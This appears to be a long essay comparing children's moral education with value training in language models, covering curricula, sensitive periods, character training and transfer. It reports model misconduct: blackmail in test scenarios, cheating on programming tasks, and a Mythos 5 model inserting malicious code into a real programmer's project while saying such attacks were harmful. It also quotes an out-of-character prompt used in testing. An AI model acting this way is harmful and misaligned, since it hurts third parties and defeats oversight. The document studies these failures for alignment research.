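A child who confesses after a story may have come to care more about honesty, or may only have learned that children usually own up. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Messaging about descriptive and injunctive norms can promote honesty in young children*, showed that learning this can be enough to make children more likely to confess. In a study of 568 Chinese children aged three to five, more of them confessed to cheating after hearing that confessions are typical, and hearing that most other children approve of confessing had a similar effect.

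Values and expectations are harder to separate in a language model, because the assistant's answers come from the model's predictions of what the assistant would write. If a model expects AIs to be honest and treats the assistant as a typical AI, it will write honest answers. But the model may not apply its expectations about AIs to the assistant. Kutasov and colleagues found that, after training on the constitution, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap persisted when they added chats with good answers in line with the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. They take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona.

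They also found that models with better recall of the constitution tended to blackmail less. This could mean that the models had absorbed the training text and not only memorised it. But training on more documents would probably improve both measures anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that knowledge of the constitution changed the models' behaviour.

A better test would put a model's expectations about AIs in conflict with its values. Researchers could tell a trained model that the other AI systems at a company routinely falsify their logs, give it a reason to falsify its own, and ask it to predict what a typical AI there would do. The model should predict falsification whether it has honest values or has learned only what to expect of AIs, but it should keep its own logs accurate only if it has honest values.

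Training documents could include stories about this situation, in which an AI stays honest among dishonest ones. A model might then pass the test because it had learned to predict honesty there too. If the stories were varied enough, the model would predict honesty in so many situations that it would have a stable tendency to behave honestly, which is all that having honest values means here.

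## The order and timing of lessons

A school that wants honest pupils has to decide when to teach honesty as well as how. It might begin with simple cases, such as owning up to a broken cup, and leave a journalist's promise to a source for the older classes. It might give each child cases that he or she can almost work out alone. It might also start in the nursery, in the belief that the earliest lessons last longest. A school could do any of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different, though people who compare training a language model with schooling often treat them as one idea.

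### Easy before hard

Developers usually shuffle a model's pretraining text, so a physics paper may come just before a nursery rhyme. Curriculum learning means choosing the order, usually from easy examples to hard ones.

The best-known early case for teaching simple material first is a 1993 paper by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. He trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, many of them with relative clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when he gave it the full mixture from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture if he limited its memory to a few words at first and then extended it. Elman suggested that children's limited memories may help them learn a language.

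Six years later, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut couldn't reproduce the result. Their networks learned at least as well, and often better, when they started with the full language instead of a simplified version. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman had given his network such small starting weights that it struggled to learn anything from the complex sentences.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in 2009 and popularised the name. One of their networks learned to recognise shapes better if it started with regular ones, such as squares and circles. Another learned to model text better if it started with passages that contained only the most common words. In 2021 Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur trained thousands of image classifiers on pools of examples that grew at a set pace, with the examples added in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or random order. Random order usually did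 as well as the others, so any benefit came from the growing pool and not from ordering the examples by difficulty. Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or when many of the labels were wrong.

In classrooms, some lessons have to come before others, since students need subtraction to do long division. But an orderly sequence can also hinder learning. In 2007 Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor had college students practise finding the volumes of four unusual solids, either one type at a time or mixed together. Students who practised one type at a time got 89% right during practice, compared with 60% for the others. A week later they got 20% right, compared with 63%. The experiment varied how the problems were grouped, not how difficult they were, but it shows that students can do well during practice and retain little.

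Recent results for language models are mixed. A curriculum that stops early leaves out the hardest text, so its benefit could come from dropping bad data rather than from the order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this by taking the text that three of its curricula had covered when the model was at its best, shuffling it, and training again. The shuffled text worked better than a random sample of the whole collection, and the same text in order worked better still. However, all three curricula had made the model worse again by the end of training.

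*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) is less encouraging. The researchers trained models of several sizes on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same phases of learning. Small models trained more steadily with the curricula, but the difference narrowed in larger ones. Sorting text by difficulty also sorts it by source, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

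Developers commonly save much of the mathematics and code for late in pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) supports this practice, because scientific and technical text contributed little in the first 10,000 steps of training and more over the next 90,000.

That fits a teacher's intuition about foundations, but the best time to use good data also depends on training settings that have no counterpart in a pupil. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find that time by measuring a finished model's error on each batch of its training text, in the order in which it trained on them. Good data helps the model most if it is placed where this error is lowest. Settings such as the size of each training step and of each batch largely determine where that point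 is, and with some schedules it comes well before the end of training.

Teaching easy material before hard is therefore a heuristic for pretraining, and its gains are usually small and sometimes absent. None of these experiments ordered lessons about values by difficulty, so it is an open question whether a model should learn about easy cases, such as broken cups, before hard ones, such as journalists' sources.

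### Difficulty matched to the learner

Vygotsky described two children who, working alone, both solve problems at the level of a typical eight-year-old. With leading questions from an adult, one can solve problems for twelve-year-olds and the other only those for nine-year-olds. He called the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help the zone of proximal development, and argued that teaching should aim at it.

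In 1976 David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor does this and called it scaffolding. Ross taught thirty children aged three to five to build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. She spent much of her effort keeping the three-year-olds interested. The four-year-olds mostly needed her to point out mistakes, and the five-year-olds mainly wanted her to check their work. The study had no untutored group, so it couldn't show that the tutoring worked. Two years later, Wood and other colleagues compared four ways of teaching the same task. Children did best afterwards if the tutor had given more help after each failure and less after each success.

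Reinforcement learning for reasoning has produced a result that sounds similar: models learn most from questions of medium difficulty. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose a computer marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model is right with probability *p*. The average score is *p*, and the variance, which measures how much the scores differ from one another, is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

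The variance of a question's score is largest when *p*, the model's chance of answering correctly, is 1/2, and it falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1. Variance matters because GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer each question several times and compares each score with the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every score equals the average. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the model then learns nothing from the question.

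*Rate or Fate?* (2026) goes further and derives how fast the pass rate itself changes. In a simplified version, one number *x* sets the pass rate through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so the average push that training gives to *x* is proportional to p(1 − p). GRPO then divides the push by the standard deviation of the scores, which is the square root of p(1 − p). To turn the change in *x* into a change in *p*, we multiply by the slope again:

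change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

| Pass rate | Variance | Chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones | Speed of improvement, compared with a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 100% |

*SPEED-RL* (2025) adds that very easy and very hard questions give more noise than signal, so extra attempts at them are mostly wasted. But if they are dropped altogether, the model may forget how to do the easy ones and never get a chance at the hard ones. *DARE* (2026) therefore keeps every question in the pool but picks those of medium difficulty more often. With one setting its formula allows, a question the model fails 10% of the time comes up about a third as often as one it fails half the time.

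In 2019 Robert Wilson and colleagues calculated that many programs learning to sort items into two categories improve fastest when they sort about 85% of them correctly, but this optimum isn't a general law of learning.

Medium difficulty is also a poor match for Vygotsky's zone, which depends on what a learner can do with help, whereas *p* measures only what the model does alone. A question that the model always fails alone but usually solves with a hint is in the zone, but the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. Adding the hint would fix this. If it raised the pass rate from 1% to 50%, the variance would be about 25 times as large. But the model would then learn to answer with a hint in its prompt, and the inoculation prompting experiments showed that such learning may not fully carry over when the prompt changes. A trainer would probably have to withdraw the hints gradually, as a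 good tutor does.

Researchers could test Vygotsky's idea with two sets of questions that a model answers correctly 5% of the time without help. Hints would raise this to 80% on the first set but only 10% on the second. The researchers would then train the model on each set without hints. The variance is the same for both sets, so the formula gives no reason to expect a difference, but Vygotsky's theory implies that the model will learn faster from the first.

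The arithmetic applies to values wherever a judge scores a model's conduct. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends it to tasks with no checkable answer, where the scores come from a written list of criteria. A model that blackmails someone in 22% of its attempts at a scenario gives a variance of 0.17. Once the rate falls to 1%, the variance is 0.01, and the model can learn little more from that scenario. A developer would then have to write more tempting scenarios. She would also have to check the judge's scoring, because scores assigned by coin toss would have the maximum variance but carry no information about the model's conduct.

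Matching difficulty to the learner is therefore sound advice for training models, and the statistical account clearly explains why. That account would have led to the same advice without Vygotsky's work.

### Do early lessons last longest?

A sensitive period is a stage of life when some kind of experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) summarises good evidence for one in language, which comes from international adoptees. Children adopted from Korea to Sweden lost their Korean and grew up with no conscious memory of it. As adults, they relearned the language's sound contrasts faster than other Swedes learned them, but they did worse than other Swedes on grammar.

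Plantinga and colleagues then put speech-recognition models through the same experience. They trained one on German, for example, and abruptly switched it to French. Its recognition of German soon fell almost to the level it would have reached with scrambled audio. But the switched models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never learned it. The traces of the first language were mainly in the lowest layers, which handle raw features of sound, and replacing those layers with another model's removed much of the advantage. A speech model doesn't mature, so ordinary learning alone can leave this kind of trace. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) found no critical period in models trained on text until they made the models less adaptable partway through training.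 The two results are compatible if early training leaves traces that help with relearning but don't preserve the ability to use the first language.

Plantinga and colleagues think the lowest layers resist change because all the higher layers depend on them. If so, the comparison with language gives little support to teaching values early. A judgement about honesty draws on grammar, facts and social understanding, but little else depends on it, so it should be about as easy to revise as the adoptees' grammar.

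There is less evidence about human conduct. In the 1960s the Perry Preschool project in Michigan assigned 123 children from poor families, mostly at random, to either a preschool programme or none. By the age of forty, 36% of those who had attended had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55% of the others. The project is evidence that early lessons can last, but it did not test whether they last longer than late ones, because the other children were not given the same amount of teaching at a later age, such as fifteen.

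Early lessons can also have a lasting effect by interfering with later learning. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small and large image classifiers on pictures with random labels before giving them the real task. The large networks caught up with networks of the same size that had started on the real task, but the small ones never did. Harwani and Zheng found a similar gap in language models of up to a billion parameters that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish and the second half mostly on English. Those models had also trained on much less English than the models they were compared with, so order explains only part of the gap. Mixing some English into the first half narrowed it.

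### Raising a model

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), by Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, makes the fullest case for teaching values early. They argue that values added after pretraining are superficial, so a clever prompt or careless fine-tuning can remove them. They propose rewriting the pretraining text so that the model's values develop along with its knowledge.

The proposal has five elements. First, the text keeps a single first-person point of view, so a novel would begin with a remark such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." Second, it presents facts as lived experience. For instance, the narrator reads about a scientist who falsified data and reflects on how one lie led to others. Third, the narrator talks with relatives, teachers and friends. Fourth, the lessons follow a planned order. For honesty, they would run from simple definitions through historical cases of corruption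 to dilemmas in medicine, journalism and law. Fifth, the text shows a commitment to the chosen values from the first fragment.

Aydin and colleagues report no experiment and present their ideas as something to think about. They acknowledge the danger of likening a model to a child, but reply that humans are our only example of a generally intelligent organism that acquired good values. That is a reason to try the idea but a weak reason to expect success, because pretraining would still differ from a child's upbringing in many ways after all five changes. Each change would also need its own test, because a developer who adopted all five and got a better model would not know whether the planned order had contributed.

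Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had already put safety into pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, they filtered harmful web pages, rewrote others to explain the danger, added examples of refusals with moral reasons, and marked harmful passages with a special tag. Attempts to extract harmful answers from their models succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for ordinary models. This shows that the combination of methods works, but not when a developer should introduce it.

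In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied that question with the same material. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model got the safety material from the beginning, one after 20% of training and one after 60%. Before getting it, the latter two trained only on text that was already safe. A fourth model never got the safety material.

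The first version of the paper favoured starting as early as possible. The abstract of the second still recommends an early start, but the results in that version mostly favour starting partway through pretraining. When the models wrote answers in the ordinary way, those that started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after training as assistants. After further training on school mathematics, a start at 20% was best. Starting from the beginning was best mainly with SafeBeam, a method in which the model drafts several continuations and drops those that it predicts the harmful tag would follow. An earlier start gives the model more practice with the tag, which would help it make those predictions.

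Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed in how much safety material they got, as well as when. The model that started on it 60% of the way through training had only 240 billion tokens left, compared with 600 billion for the one that started at the beginning. So if an early start does better, the reason could be the extra material. But that can't explain why a later start did better on less material. The researchers suggest that it might help a model to learn about the world in general before it learns what is dangerous in it, which would support teaching easy material before hard. However, the safety figures come from repeated answers by the same models, so they don't show how much the ranking would change if someone repeated the pretraining.

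### The same lessons, early or late

Tice and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their documents about well-behaved AIs. They added the documents throughout training, only in the last tenth, or only in the last hundredth. Before assistant training, the documents added late changed the models' choices most. Afterwards, the model that had trained on them throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that got them only at the very end. The first model had trained on about eleven times as many of these tokens, and the researchers trained each model only once, so the two-point gap is weak evidence for starting early. They conclude that adding the documents in the last tenth of training gives most of the benefit.

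Neither experiment gave early and late learners the same amount of practice. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did so in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Their team includes several proponents of model raising, including Aydin. They had a separate model write short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, each judging the document by a constitution. One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, while another trained on the same reflections only in the final stage. Both then had the same training as assistants.

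The model that had the reflections throughout followed the constitution better than the model that got them late, especially on hard questions, where it led by 14 points. In moral dilemmas unlike its training, it chose the risky option 19 points less often. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values, whereas the model that got the reflections late favoured learning and creativity, as did a model with no reflections. In a smaller pair of models with less training, the leads were only about 7 and 4 points.

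This is the best evidence so far that it helps to start teaching values early. Someone who saw training simply as exposure to text wouldn't have expected such a gap from the same text. The experiment also gives some support to the first-person element of model raising, since third-person reflections improved constitution-following very little in the smaller models. The researchers left the documents in their usual order, so the experiment didn't test a planned sequence.

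But the winning model's lessons both started earlier and continued to the end, while the other model had all of its lessons in one burst. People remember more when they space out practice than when they cram, which is among the most reliable findings about human memory. Developers also usually shrink the training steps near the end of pretraining, so late lessons may change the weights less. Either the spacing or the smaller steps could produce the result without any sensitive period. The measurements are also limited, because Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models gave to fixed options and didn't observe the models carrying out tasks.

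The benefit in the dilemmas also depended on later training. Most of it disappeared unless the assistant's example conversations were written in the same reflective style, which apparently connected the assistant with the character from pretraining. An early lesson may therefore need a reminder in later training before it affects conduct.

However, the model given reflections only late in training resisted attempts to trick it into fulfilling harmful requests at least as well as the model given them throughout.

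### What later training wears away

Developers usually keep training a model for other purposes after it behaves well, and this can undo the good behaviour even if the new material is harmless. Supporters of teaching values early expect early lessons to survive further training better. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Maini and Sam's work as showing that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later.

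The clearest evidence against this comes from refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on two blocks of 500 million tokens, one about safety and one of ordinary web text. Only the order of the blocks differed. They then trained all the copies on the same examples of refusing harmful requests, and after that on the same data about people's preferences for helpful answers. Averaged over three tests, this last stage cut the refusal rate by 36 points in copies trained on the safety block first, and by 21 points in those trained on it last.

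This protection showed only once later training began to wear the refusals away. Before that, in a related comparison, a copy whose final block was about safety refused no more often than one whose final block was web text. The protection also shrank from 9 points when the block was about 1% of all pretraining to half a point when it was about 0.01%. The protected copies turned down more harmless requests too, so they had kept a general readiness to refuse, which doesn't show much understanding of right and wrong.

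The evidence on skills is more balanced. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) taught a small model from a fixed amount of text about music, then trained it on chemistry. Saving all the music text for a separate stage after pretraining made the model best at music at first, but moving some of it into pretraining made it better at music after the chemistry training. Splitting the text between the two stages worked best.

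For safety, the evidence that it helps to split lessons between pretraining and later training is less clear. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues inserted short safety checks into one model's pretraining text and taught the same habit again afterwards. Another model learned the habit only after pretraining. The habit survived harmless fine-tuning in both models, but under deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples it lasted longer in the first. The first model had also had more practice, which could explain the difference.

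Minder and colleagues also trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The models' values got worse whether they had learned them early or late, but the models trained with reflections from the start stayed ahead. Starting early did not protect refusals in the same way. On one test, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples did more for refusals than any choice about timing. It brought the share back to about 2% and also restored most of what the models had lost in values.

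The claim that early lessons last longest is therefore doubtful for refusals, since the only experiment that reversed the order of equal blocks favoured the later block. The claim has some support for broader values from one careful experiment, but that experiment compared spread-out lessons with late ones. Nobody has yet tested early lessons that then stop, as the adoptees' exposure to Korean did. Researchers could give the same reflections to one model in the first tenth of pretraining, to another in the last tenth and to a third throughout, and then train all three on chemistry. If models have a sensitive period, the first model's values should hold up best, whereas the research on spaced practice suggests that the third's would. Until this is tested, the safest plan for a developer is to teach values throughout pretraining, return to them near the end, and keep some of the old examples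 in any later training.

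## Whether trained character carries over to new situations

Good behaviour can survive later training and still be limited to the situations in which a model learned it. Similarly, a boy may never cheat in maths but cheat at football and lie to his parents. He has a good habit in one classroom but not an honest character, because character here means traits that hold across situations.

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that character traits such as justice come from practice. People become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building. Philosophers call this habituation. Aristotle noticed that this seems circular, because it looks as if only a just person could do just acts. He answered that a beginner can do the right thing under someone else's direction. Her acts show virtue only once she knows what she is doing, chooses the acts for their own sake, and acts from a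 settled disposition. She also needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for.

If Aristotle is right, enough practice in good conduct should produce good conduct in situations nobody rehearsed. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how far practice carries over, and the results have been mostly discouraging.

### How far practice and honesty spread in people

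Around 1900, many schools defended teaching Latin by saying that it strengthened the mind in general. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested that kind of claim with simpler tasks. People who had practised estimating the areas of small rectangles improved much less at judging larger areas and other shapes. Practice at spotting words containing both an *e* and an *s* did little to help people spot other combinations of letters. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two tasks share elements. Charles Judd's dart-throwing experiment supports the rival view that a learner who grasps a general principle can apply it to tasks that look different.

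In studies published between 1928 and 1930, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May looked for general traits by giving about 11,000 American children chances to cheat, lie or steal in class, at parties, in sports and at home. For example, some children marked their own tests without knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. The correlation between two different tests of honesty averaged only about 0.2. If half the children cheated on each test, that correlation would mean that a child who cheated on one had a 60% chance of cheating on the other, compared with 40% for a child who was honest. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

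Later psychologists pointed out that one test is a poor measure of any trait. If every pair of tests has a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* tests should correlate with the average of *k* similar ones by:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* at 0.2, ten tests give 2/2.8, or about 0.71. So the same data can show that children differ fairly reliably in overall honesty, even though nobody can predict from one maths test whether a child will cheat at football. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris have used findings like Hartshorne and May's to argue that few people have the sort of character Aristotle described. Aristotle's defenders reply that he never expected most people to have it.

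Programmes that try to teach character have a mixed record. In 2010 the US Department of Education's research institute reported a trial of seven such programmes in 84 elementary schools. Researchers randomly assigned each school to adopt a programme or continue its usual practice, and followed pupils from third to fifth grade. On average, the programmes improved neither behaviour nor social and emotional skills. The comparison schools also taught character in their own ways, so the trial shows only that the new programmes added little to this. In 2011 Joseph Durlak and colleagues reported better results after pooling studies of 213 programmes that taught social and emotional skills. Positive social behaviour rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although fewer than half of the studies assigned pupils at random.

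People who know what is right often fail to act on it. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent forty theology students one at a time to another building to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Half the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Of these, 53% offered help, compared with 29% of the others, but forty people are too few to show whether the topic mattered.

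### What developers mean by a model's character

Developers, like teachers, have reason to want general traits because they can't foresee every request. In 2024 Anthropic described character training that mostly aimed at broad traits, such as telling people the truth even when they don't want to hear it, and avoided giving Claude narrow opinions where possible. Anthropic went further in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It asked for honesty strict enough to exclude white lies, care for people affected by Claude's actions as well as for its users, and support for human oversight. It set a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, but otherwise preferred judgement to rules.

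In its constitution, Anthropic argues for judgement partly because a narrow habit could damage a model's character in general. For example, developers might train a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses feelings, even when this doesn't serve the person. Anthropic worries that the model could learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and that this trait would then affect its behaviour elsewhere.

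Companies publish few details of how they do character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first openly available version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of eleven characters. Some characters were defined by style, such as a sarcastic one and a poetic one. Others were defined by values, including a "loving" character, a "flourishing" one that puts humanity's good first, and a deliberately malicious one.

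The researchers first wrote a constitution for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. The one for the humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next step resembles Aristotle's practice under direction. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of questions with the constitution in its instructions, and the small model answered the same questions without it. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model. It combines the two RLHF formulas given earlier. The formula for the best-trained model implies that an answer's score is β × log(p/p₀), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a question. Substituting this into Bradley and Terry's formula gives:

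P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(p_A/p₀_A) − log(p_B/p₀_B)]))

Here A is the larger model's answer and B is the small model's own. This probability starts at 50% for each pair, because *p* equals p₀ for both answers before training, and training raises it. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, so making A a hundred times as likely and B a hundredth as likely would raise it to only about 72%. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from the original.

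The last step has no close counterpart in Aristotle. Each newly trained model wrote 10,000 answers to prompts to reflect on its own character, for example by writing a biography of itself. It also wrote both sides of 2,000 conversations. The researchers then trained the model on this writing. The nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed its eight guiding principles. Such details go beyond the original constitution, and the researchers suspect that they help the model develop the character more fully.

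### Testing how deep the character goes

Maiya and colleagues tested the models by trying to get them out of character. They asked the models 500 ordinary questions and added instructions such as "ignore any role-play and answer as your real self." A separate program then predicted which of the eleven characters each answer came from. Models that had only been told to play a character often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models usually stayed in character.

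In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The table shows how well the program recognised the intended character in that reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the larger model's answers | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus the model's own reflections | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

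The models trained on the reflections clearly did better, but they also had more training. Comparing them with models trained instead on 12,000 more answers from the larger model would show whether the reflection itself mattered.

A third test measured which traits the models preferred to show. The researchers repeatedly offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had GLM 4.5 Air judge which it had chosen. Training on a constitution made a model more likely to choose the traits the constitution described and less likely to choose their opposites, which it hadn't mentioned. Training also made different models more alike. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

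These results show that a character can persist when a model is prompted to drop it, which is part of what Aristotle meant by a settled disposition. But they mostly concern manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. None of the tests gave a model tools and a reason to misbehave, so a model could pass them all and still blackmail Kyle while keeping its trained manner.

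### Varied practice

Kutasov and colleagues tested a simple way to make good conduct carry over beyond ordinary chat. They took Anthropic's existing safety conversations, kept the users' harmful requests unchanged, and added descriptions of tools the model could call, along with longer and more varied instructions. Some of these instructions described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools were never useful for the task, and a person was always present in the conversation, so the modified conversations still looked quite unlike a honeypot test.

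When the researchers mixed this material into reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests. According to the introduction, misconduct fell substantially, but the results section describes a "small but significant improvement" in how quickly the model got better. They changed the tools and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped.

Research on people has found much the same effect. In 1978 Steven Smith, Arthur Glenberg and Robert Bjork had students study a list of forty words twice, either in one room or in two different rooms. When tested in a new room, those who had studied in two rooms remembered about 24 words, compared with about 16 for the others. The rooms were unrelated to the words, just as the tools were to the harmful requests. Varying the task itself can help too. Also in 1978, Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth found that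 children who practised throwing beanbags at targets two and four feet away did better at three feet than children who had practised only at three feet. Later studies of movement have given less consistent results.

The statistical account explains the tool result just as well. If every harmful request in training comes in a plain chat, the model could learn to refuse harmful requests in general or only in plain chats, and the examples fit both habits equally. Adding unused tools to some of the conversations gives the model examples that fit only the broader habit. Advice to vary the setting is therefore a useful heuristic, and it matters more as developers train models for more kinds of work with tools.

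### When good behaviour spreads widely

The strongest evidence that a good trait can spread comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment on rewards for beneficial behaviour. They wrote conversations that called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in fields including law, education and engineering. These conversations made up only 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was ordinary training. The model did better than one given the same amount of entirely ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests from outside the experiment, and its average advantage over all 53 was 9.1 points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

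In a stricter version, every conversation in that 5% was about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One test gave the model programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, and its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. We would not expect a medical student who learns to be candid about uncertain diagnoses to stop cheating at programming as a result.

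Another comparison shows that the conversation topics didn't produce the gains. When the researchers kept the multi-field conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding those traits had produced significant gains on seven of them.

The traits also held up better when the researchers deliberately trained models to give bad medical advice. A model that had earlier been rewarded for beneficial traits gave advice almost as bad as the comparison model's, but its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other. This comparison is less fair than the rest because the other model had never been through this reinforcement learning, and ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

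Jagadeesh and colleagues also did for models roughly what Hartshorne and May had done for children, checking whether OpenAI models that did well on one test of alignment also did well on others. The average correlation was 0.107, which is above chance but about half the figure for children's honesty. A lower figure is unsurprising, because the models' tests covered much more than honesty, including factual accuracy and resistance to manipulation. By the formula for averaging tests, the average of ten such tests would have a correlation of about 0.55 with the average of another ten, and with fifty tests in each set the correlation would be about 0.86. We can therefore learn little about a model's character from one good result on a blackmail test, but quite a lot from a large and varied set of tests.

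Training can raise scores on most tests even if those scores are only weakly correlated with each other. Pupils' marks in French and gymnastics may be nearly unrelated, yet more sleep could raise both.

### When it doesn't spread

People who work on this inside Anthropic are less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update explains what the company's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, plans to study. It isn't an experiment, but the team has seen many more training runs than Anthropic has published.

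One incident shows that a model's conduct can differ widely from its judgement. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model tried to slip malicious code into a project run by a real programmer unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the situation in simulation.

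On a task this long, the model periodically continues from a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited the summary to include as many as sixteen pieces of evidence that the programmer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model carry on with the task or asked it directly about the programmer and the limits of the test. With about four pieces of evidence, the model more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

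Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they themselves said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that didn't attack, but it also reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which could explain its restraint.

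Part of the gap may arise because a question about harm mentions harm just before the model answers, whereas the text of the task is mostly about getting into a computer system. In runs where the models attacked, they explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Darley and Batson similarly suspected that some of the hurried students never really took in that the man needed help. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had too little information about Anthropic's training to test this.

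A further experiment could ask the model the direct question midway through the task, then let it continue. If the attacks stopped, the main problem would be that nothing in the task had prompted the model to make that judgement. If they continued, better moral judgement alone would be unlikely to help, and the model would need practice in acting on its judgement during long tasks.

### Does either theory of transfer predict the difference?

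Thorndike and Woodworth would expect the effects of training to spread only to situations that share elements with the training. Someone who believes in general traits would expect them to spread wherever the trait is relevant. If "elements" means visible features such as topic and format, each theory explains some of the results for models but not others.

| What the model learned, and where it was tested | Result | Visible shared elements | General traits |
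|---|---|---|---|
| Writing insecure code, tested on unrelated questions | Wide spread | Fails | Fits |
| Good conduct in health conversations, tested on programming | Wide spread | Fails | Fits |
| Refusing temptation in honeypots, tested on broader audits | Little spread | Fits | Fails |
| Refusals with unused tools present, tested on honeypots | Faster improvement | Fits | No clear prediction |
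| Sound answers about an attack, tested on the task itself | Little spread | Fits | Fails |

A defender of Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements could count malice as a shared element. But if anything can count as one once the result is known, the theory predicts nothing. Critics have long made this objection.

In a language model, the elements can be made exact. For any example, we can calculate how steeply the penalty would rise if each weight were increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the example's gradient, *g*. A small training step moves every weight against its slope, at a speed η, so the penalty on a different example changes by approximately:

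−η × (g_training · g_new)

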